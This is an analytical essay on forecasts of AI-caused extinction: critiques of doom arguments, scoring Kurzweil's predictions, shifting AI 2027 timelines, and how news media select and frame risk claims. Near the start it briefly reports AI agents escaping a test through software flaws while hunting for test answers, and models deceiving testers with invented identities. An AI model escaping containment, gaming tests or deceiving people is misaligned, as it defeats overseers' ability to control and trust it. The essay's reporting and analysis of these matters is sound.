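In November 2025, El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both depend on Good's sequence of an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment, and that nobody had observed any step of it in sixty years. He thought that talk of extinction hid the growing power of a few companies, let them pose as the only responsible guardians of AI, and led the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

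Events of 2026 have overtaken several of his factual premises:

- **AI lacks autonomous agency.** The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in got out through unknown software flaws while looking for the answers to a test. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) adds that models deceived people and invented false identities during testing. Intractable, lethal misalignment, which he also listed, remains unobserved.
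- **Progress shows no break.** El Louadi looked at loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. METR calculated in November 2026, from records that OpenAI had published, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.
- **Humans supply all the improvement.** AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. His stricter claim survives, as Anthropic says that no system can yet develop its own successor unaided.
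- **Revenues lag.** Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. It also lost $80.7 billion in those six months, so his suspicion of a bubble is not refuted.

His charts were weak from the start. He calculated the line labelled as observed loss from the growth in computing power, using a 2020 formula, rather than plotting measured losses. The formula makes loss fall as a fixed power of computing power, so if computing power grows by a constant percentage each year, the logarithm of the loss falls by the same amount every year. The line would therefore have been straight even if a break had occurred. A second chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose, but a test marked out of 100 leaves little room for gains once models answer most of it correctly.

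El Louadi's argument from sixty years without an intelligence explosion has a similar gap. The absence of an event is evidence against a theory only over the period when the theory predicts it. Good's explosion starts with a machine that designs machines better than people do, and for most of those years no machine could write a useful program. The coming years are a fairer test. If AI does most of the work of building AI for a long time without an explosion, that will support him. His worry about a few companies' power doesn't depend on this argument.

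### Weighing the reasons or avoiding the subject

El Louadi's premises were specific enough for events to contradict, which is a good sign that he was weighing reasons. Many of the experts who doubt that AI will kill everyone are weighing reasons too. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to extract the reasoning behind opinions voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about extinction. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts.

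Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger. For example, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need software that never has a fault. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Evidence could change either man's view, for instance by showing whether defences keep up with attacks. The study covers only the reasons podcast guests give in public, which may not be the ones that led them to their opinions.

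People can consider the warnings in good faith without knowing an important argument for them. Field found that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's claim that a machine built to make paperclips would avoid being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Members of the public have even less time for the details, and they can reasonably give less weight to people whose earlier predictions failed.

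Avoidance is harder to recognise, because people can use any of these reasons to avoid the subject. For example, two people might say that AI only does what someone programs it to do, and then hear about the Hugging Face break-in. One raises her estimate of the danger, or explains why she thinks an escape from a test is weak evidence about extinction. The other says that climate change is more urgent and, when questioned about that, that fears about AI come from films. Switching objections doesn't prove that he is avoiding the subject, since the later ones may be sound, but he has not considered whether any fact should change his mind.

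An experiment could better test whether people avoid reading about AI and extinction because they don't want to think about death. Researchers could ask people how believable they find two headlines, one on AI and extinction and one on an AI danger that kills nobody, then let them choose which article to read. The articles would be equally long and difficult. If people avoid thoughts of death, many should choose the other article even when they found the extinction headline more believable.

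## What happens when the predicted dates are missed or overtaken?

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did. Sceptics can cite many misses like his, but few people have gone through a forecaster's claims and scored them, and the results have depended heavily on who did the scoring.

### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

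Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the late 1990s, makes many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure his admirers often repeat, according to Luu's *Futurist predictions*. In an earlier tally for the same book, Kurzweil had rated 102 of 108 predictions correct or essentially correct. The 86% score also had commercial value, since he had helped to found Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course in exponential technology, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

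Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which came from the same book as those for 2009, and Slashdot reported the results.

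| Grader | Year predicted | Number of statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier tally | 2009 | 108 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from the wording. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people clipped iPods to their blouses, carried phones in their pockets and wore hearing aids with computers inside. A reader in 1999 might have pictured a computer sewn into a jacket. "Commonly" has no number attached and "personal computer" has no definition, so both readings are possible. Kurzweil also counted cameras and music players as portable computers,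 which made it true that most portable computers had no keyboard. When something he predicted was still a few years off, he could call the prediction "essentially correct", arguing that the book had made its predictions by decade.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the predictions are divided. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. That scores 50% if the halves count as separate predictions, even though the second took little foresight, and zero if they count as one.

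Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for his predictions for 2009. They were fairly specific, and getting a third of them right over ten years is not bad, though nobody had asked other people in 1999 to make the same predictions for comparison. His predictions for 2019 did much worse. Some were merely late; for example, one commenter in 2020 thought apps that translate a conversation as people speak had only recently begun to work.

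### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to Alan Turing's in 1950. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

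A prediction of 15 to 25 years suits a forecaster because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check. Such a prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who made it in 1980 expected the event in 1995–2005 and was wrong, but a forecaster who made it in 2012 expected the event in 2027–2037, which many forecasters today find reasonable.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict the great technological breakthrough for just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. Kurzweil, who takes large numbers of supplements in the hope of living to see the singularity, will be 97 in 2045. If the law held, the predicted dates would cluster around the end of each forecaster's life expectancy, but only about one in eight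 fell within five years of it, and the rest were widely scattered on both sides. Hope of rescue may still influence particular people, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

### From 2027 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the changes to its forecasts in unusual detail. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past medians for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table gives their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave only the size of the change, about a year and a half.

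| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the group's model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events were moving more slowly than in the story |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Little change |
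| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Coding agents had improved faster than expected |

In August the predicted dates moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also graded the story and estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as it had predicted. They admitted that China had not combined its AI companies into one national effort, which the story had predicted would happen by then. Their biggest error was expecting AI to become much more salient to the public. The survey they used to check this showed no rise.

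Then METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows the work, some company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using the AI ones.

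*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. If METR's report on this assumption is right, the correction that made the group look more sober in January was a mistake.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post on his widely read AI blog, thought that many people rushing to earlier dates should have moved months before. Lifland's history gives this some support. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his median five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, each time to an earlier date. A forecaster who can guess which way the next revision will go should already have made it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would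 go the same way only one time in sixteen. Mowshowitz also worried about overreaction, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

News outlets simplified these changes. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and the Irish Examiner reprinted the article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Croatian magazine Bug.hr ran the headline "He predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027, but now he has changed his mind", though the original scenario had placed extinction in 2030 and in only one of its two endings. The new forecast gave no date for extinction, so the magazine stated in a subheading that nobody was predicting it any more. The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg reported that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed.

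These reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, newspapers had taken its website's default dates, which were based on Lifland's assumptions, and attributed them to Kokotajlo. Readers would have seen a seven-year delay, from 2027 to 2034, while Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. The Independent also printed his public remark that his group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

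*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented the January story as news on 12 October 2026, although two updates since January had moved the forecast earlier. Five weeks later, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), on the American military news site Defense One, gave the possible arrival of superintelligence as "as soon as next year". Someone who saw only those two headlines would reasonably conclude that the experts had no idea. Both articles appeared before 2027, so the date in the forecast's title had not yet passed.

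### When progress comes early

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that by mid-2022 the best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a test made up of school competition problems. The best AI scored 50%. Lifland wrote at the time that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on this test and another, and he moved his median forecast ten years earlier.

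AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was a larger surprise. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

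When an event arrives earlier than predicted, the forecast was still wrong, but it attracts less mockery than a missed date, partly because the predicted date doesn't pass without the event. Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025, but that forecasters as a whole had no reason to change their views much as a result.

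In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Those dates have not yet arrived, but progress has already passed one of the panel's nearer forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model managed tasks of an hour and a half at the required success rate of 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of three hours and six minutes. That was more than the public had expected by the end of the year.

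At the four months per doubling that Kokotajlo assumed in April, a model would get from there to eight hours in late October 2026, ahead of all three groups. By December, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more, but "often" is a looser standard than 80% of the time, and success depends heavily on the tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff to argue that AI can handle only far shorter tasks in messy real work than in tests. He found that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, so a forecast could be right about test results but wrong about real work.

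Most experts still expect AGI much later than the *AI 2027* group does. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though the result is easy to misreport as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The panel's definition of AGI was also less demanding than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, so the difference in dates is larger than it looks.

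Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the public barely changed its estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of human beings is a 10, the panel's average rating rose by 0.07 among the public, 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

### Do false alarms cost forecasters their audience?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a missed date makes people less willing to listen to the next forecast about AI. Meteorologists have studied the effect of false alarms for longer, since roughly three in four American tornado warnings turn out to be false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where recent warnings had more often been false. An increase of one standard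 deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

False alarms had a milder effect in the case of hurricanes. In 1996 officials ordered people on the South Carolina coast to leave before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), found that the false alarms had little influence on whether residents left the next time. Residents also weighed other information, including their own judgement of the storm.

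AI forecasts differ from hurricane and tornado warnings in ways that probably make a miss more damaging to forecasters' credibility. A hurricane that misses one town may still hit another, and people who evacuated can see the damage on the news. A missed superintelligence forecast leaves no such evidence that the danger was real. Audiences may also lump all forecasters together, so that Good's missed date counts against Kokotajlo, who was born after Good set it. On the other hand, a family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings in a spring, each settled within the hour, while most dated AI forecasts take years to expire, and many listeners will have forgotten them by then.

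Unlike weather forecasters, people who forecast human extinction can't be judged by their record on it. Every extinction forecast whose date has passed was wrong, but this would be so however good or bad the forecasters were, because nobody would be alive to see a correct one. Forecasters can instead be judged on their predictions of earlier steps, such as what AI can do by a certain year.

The other usual comparison is with groups whose prophecies failed. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucer. They reported that when no flood came, believers who had avoided publicity began to seek it. This finding became famous but now looks doubtful. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's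 archived papers to argue that the group had sought converts beforehand, that members soon gave up the belief, and that the undercover researchers had interfered.

The Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ's return on 22 October 1844, are better documented. Most drifted away after what they called the Great Disappointment. A small group decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and this group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. Kurzweil did something somewhat similar when he counted iPods as fulfilling one of his predictions.

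These cases offer some evidence about committed believers, who had given up jobs, crops or friends for a date. They are a poor guide to newspaper readers, who have given up nothing and can stop paying attention. Unlike Miller's followers, Kokotajlo and Lifland state probabilities and change them in public before the deadline. People who read them closely may trust them more for this, while people who see only headlines get the impression of a prophet moving the date.

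Stating a probability may reduce the damage from a missed forecast. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, published in 2015, people acting as road managers decided each night whether to salt the roads against ice. More false alarms lowered their trust in the advice and made their decisions somewhat worse. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. However, the players could learn what "30%" meant from the nightly results, which nobody can do with a single forecast about superintelligence.

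### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Forecasters can avoid disputes like the one over Kurzweil's iPods by defining their terms in advance. "Computers will commonly be embedded in clothing" could have read: "In a 2009 survey of at least 1,000 American adults, 20% or more will be wearing a garment or a piece of jewellery with a computer built into it; a phone in a pocket does not count." This version is clumsier and less likely to sell books, but people who otherwise disagree would have to score it the same way.

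Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but judges it unlikely to come true. It restates the claim so that events can prove it true or false, and sets out what would have to happen along the way. These intermediate predictions are useful because they can be checked early, while there is still time to adjust.

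Smaller predictions help distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, and another gives 20%. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the machine doesn't arrive, the first forecaster scores 0.36 and the second 0.04. If it does, they score 0.16 and 0.64. Either way, one result is weak evidence of skill, because the first forecaster allowed a 40% chance that the machine wouldn't arrive. Over thirty or forty smaller predictions, the better forecaster will usually have the lower average score, provided the predictions don't all depend on the same trend.

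Forecasters need to state the conditions attached to a date as carefully as the date itself. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates described what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and its authors had not all been assuming the same thing. They now forecast what would happen without a slowdown. This is clearer, but if a government or a company slows development in 2027 and the predicted AI doesn't appear, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Forecasters could solve this by also publishing an overall probability that accounts for a possible slowdown. For example, a forecaster who sees a 60% chance of the AI arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out for the year, can publish an overall forecast of 42%, which anyone can score on 1 January 2028.

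## How do news media select and frame these claims?

A forecast needs definitions, a deadline and conditions before anyone can check its accuracy, but a headline has room for about ten words. Editors ignore most forecasts and cut most of the content from the others, following habits much older than AI.

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge suggested that editors choosing foreign news favour events that happen within a day or so, are surprising, bad and easy to understand, and involve famous people or powerful countries. Researchers now call such qualities news values.

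Forecasters usually reach the front page by doing something on a particular day, because a belief about 2035 is not itself an event. Geoffrey Hinton's fears became a worldwide story in May 2023 because he had just left Google to speak about them freely, and resigning also brought worldwide coverage to the much less famous Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Forecasts of gradual change, such as people slowly losing their influence over the economy, have no such day, so the news is usually the publication of a paper.

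Fame also affects which forecasts get attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which covers 12,000 articles from 2025, reports that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, and Dario Amodei, whose company presents itself as the cautious one, 4%. Carma sells media monitoring, and it counted coverage of every kind, including lawsuits and business deals. Still, Altman and Musk already have an audience for their forecasts that a forecaster with a better record may never get.

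Conflict also makes a claim more likely to be covered. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he rejects their fears of human extinction. A reporter can accurately describe this as a feud among the "godfathers of AI", but readers then don't learn what thousands of other researchers think.

### What happens to a number

On 24 March 2023, The New York Times published a guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that a survey had questioned over 700 academics and researchers, and that half had put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more.

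The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2022. About 740 people answered some part of it, but only 162 answered the question behind the essay's figure, so "half" meant about 81 people. That question was about extinction caused by a failure to control AI. Another 149 people answered a broader question, about extinction caused by AI in any way, and their median was 5%, which the essay did not report. As with Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, the narrower event got the higher figure, so the answers must have depended on wording or on who happened to get which question.

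Headlines leave out more of the details. Columbia Journalism Review collected alarmist headlines from 2023, including one that began "'Godfather of AI' says AI could kill humans". It includes an event and a famous source but no date, mechanism or condition, and "could" is consistent with any probability above zero.

A shortened warning may even encourage the work it was meant to stop. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, give the example of a campaigner who argues that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate AI strictly. If only the first half is reported, investors hear a reason to hurry. The best-known case they cite is Altman's remark in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against building such machines, was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing, and Anthis and colleagues did not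 measure how often warnings backfire.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published since January 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any hopes or fears it contained, from a list that included losing control of AI and both a good and a bad singularity.

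Coverage of AI shrank after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI, along with "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning".

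That tripling started from a small base. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers had marked it as a mention. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it included were errors. If the rule did equally badly on loss of control, around 45 of the 231 mentions were about something else.

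Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both a term for AI and a term for risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. The search could also catch articles that aren't about the risks of AI, such as one about a bank that uses AI to judge risky loans.

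### From disappointment to alarm

Just before ChatGPT's release, elite American newspapers expressed disappointment with AI more often than fear of it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of them and costs in 37%. The most common complaint, found in over half, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

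*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 400 sentences from news articles that used the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and half from after. It reports that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was often neutral or was helping to fight the danger. Much of the increase came from sentences about everyday crimes committed with AI, such as fraud, though some came from sentences expressing a vaguer unease.

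A group of researchers that included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguished decisive from accumulative catastrophes, sorted this argument into four narratives in 2024:

- **Existential risk:** future AI could escape human control and even cause extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** AI will solve global problems, its risks are minimal, and people should build it quickly.
- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculation about the distant future.
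- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with both present harms and existential ones.

According to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a Hertie School article summary, 46% of news articles about generative AI were negative, and positive coverage was declining. That percentage measures tone, not the share of coverage each narrative received, because an article that criticizes talk of extinction can be as negative as one that predicts extinction.

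Other counts differ on the tone of coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that treated AI as an economic story. Both could be right, since the British analysis looked only at headlines from a few unusual months, while many of the studies in the review covered earlier years.

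### How often is extinction the subject?

The best count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model found that 16,312 of them reported at least one harm or risk, and sorted each of these into one or more categories.

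| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, biased systems |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying on AI too much |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions |

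The two years and ten months studied include the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, yet only about one in fourteen articles reporting harms from AI mentioned an existential danger. The articles that did made up about 2.8% of all the AI articles collected.

The count is approximate. Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the examples that people had labelled, so the model may have missed some articles, and it put others in the wrong category. They also couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls, so a forecast that appeared mainly in the Financial Times or The Economist would barely appear in the count.

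Right-wing outlets mentioned existential danger in 9.1% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share, at 9.0%, and Africa had the lowest. A similar analysis of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles about AI's harms and 25% of Israeli ones.

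Most of the Swedish newspaper articles examined in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) did not argue that AI was risky. As coverage grew, arguments about short-term risks increased more than arguments about long-term ones. One article about long-term risks accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

### Is the news gloomy about AI, or just gloomy?

North American news is unusually negative in general, including about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two AI models to state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American morals used words such as "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation" more often, and "progress" and "cooperation" less often.

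Piper and Pearman then added 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same searches but were not mainly about AI. A North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles about other topics had a 41% chance, so the region's newspapers were less negative about AI than about the other topics in the sample.

North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. Among articles with the same tone, the gap was five points. Piper and Pearman take this as a sign that general negativity explains most of the difference, and their comparison with other subjects supports this. But an article may be negative because its reporter is worried about AI, so comparing only equally negative articles may hide some of that worry. The data also end in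 September 2024, before most of the incidents that have since made AI look dangerous.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had much of what editors look for in a story, including Musk's signature, a specific demand and a dispute within the industry.

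Time magazine amplified the open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems by publishing an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut down such training entirely. The next day, a Fox News correspondent at the White House quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed. Vice reported that some people listed as signatories had never signed the letter. Reuters reported that some of the researchers cited in the letter objected to how it used their work.

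These last two reports were useful, though they checked only names and footnotes. A reporter can call a supposed signatory to ask whether he signed, but she can't find out that way whether a system more powerful than GPT-4 would escape control. To assess that claim, she would have to work through the argument with people who disagree about it.

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as one of the events that fed AI hype, and quotes Harari's claim from the same spring that new AI tools threatened the survival of civilisation. "Hype" is confusing here because it groups people who want to sell the technology with people who want to stop it.

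The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed in May. The New York Times reported the warning under a headline with the words "risk of extinction". In June, *Nature* published a call to stop talking about doomsday, and The Atlantic ran an article called "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". These critics objected mainly that the statement drew attention away from other issues. It didn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so they had little reasoning to check.

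### *AI 2027* and its one careful auditor

*AI 2027* gave journalists far more to check. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote about it on the day it came out, 3 April 2025, and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the forecast lacked scientific grounding. In May, Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for the Times's opinion section, and Vice-President J. D. Vance told Douthat that he had read the forecast. The New Yorker built an article, "Two Paths for A.I.", around the contrast between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Critics online mocked the scenario as science fiction.

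The closest check on the arithmetic came from a physicist who blogs as "titotal", who published a critique of the model behind the forecast's dates in June 2025. One of his objections was that the curve in the accelerating version reaches infinity on the same date whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so the starting point, which the forecasters had taken from careful measurements, has no effect on that date. Eli Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of his criticisms and corrected their model. That summer Lifland moved to later dates, partly because of these corrections.

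A newspaper could have commissioned this work, but it took a specialist many hours, and its main finding was about the shape of a curve. It involved no famous source or resignation, and readers would have needed algebra to follow any conflict in it.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

When Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, The New York Times amplified and mocked it. Roose profiled Yudkowsky at length, while the newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared following the book's tangents to being locked in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms for the first time.

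David Shariatmadari's review in The Guardian was much more respectful. New Scientist ran a headline saying that AI was not going to kill everyone, despite the book's claims. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called people like the book's authors "useful idiots" whose warnings flatter the companies they oppose. Vox's Sigal Samuel wrote that the book offered a worldview more than an argument, and compared it with the rival view that AI is a normal technology.

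Some of the most detailed criticism came from writers who already took the danger seriously. Scott Alexander's review for Astral Codex Ten went through the book's analogies one by one. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that its case depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities that the authors barely defend. Sudden and gradual accounts of AI progress disagree mainly about whether such a jump will happen, and a critic who finds the subject absurd has no reason to examine that question. General reviewers are also expected to judge the prose, and the book's parables gave them plenty to dislike.

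### Two essays in February 2026

Early in 2026, two pieces of writing reached huge audiences without newspapers selecting them first. One was "Something Big Is Happening," which Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed the coming pandemic, and warned that AI would soon do to other office jobs what it had already done to his own programming work.

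Shumer's essay drew tens of millions of views within days. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so nobody knows how many people read it to the end. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, pointed out that Shumer had used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete but did not mention that they were for a 50% success rate.

Later that month Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when AI has replaced large numbers of office workers. Those workers have cut their spending, which has hurt other companies and led them to replace more workers. Unemployment has passed 10%, and American shares have lost more than a third of their value. Citrini called this a scenario, not a prediction.

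On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Several companies named in the memo, including DoorDash and American Express, fell much further, and financial reporters linked the falls to the memo. President Trump had also announced new tariffs that weekend, so the memo can't account for the whole fall. The losses among the companies it named are better evidence of its effect, though comparing them with similar companies it left out would be fairer than comparing them with the whole market. Some investors who didn't believe the scenario may also have sold because they expected others to believe it, as in Jedlička's bank run.

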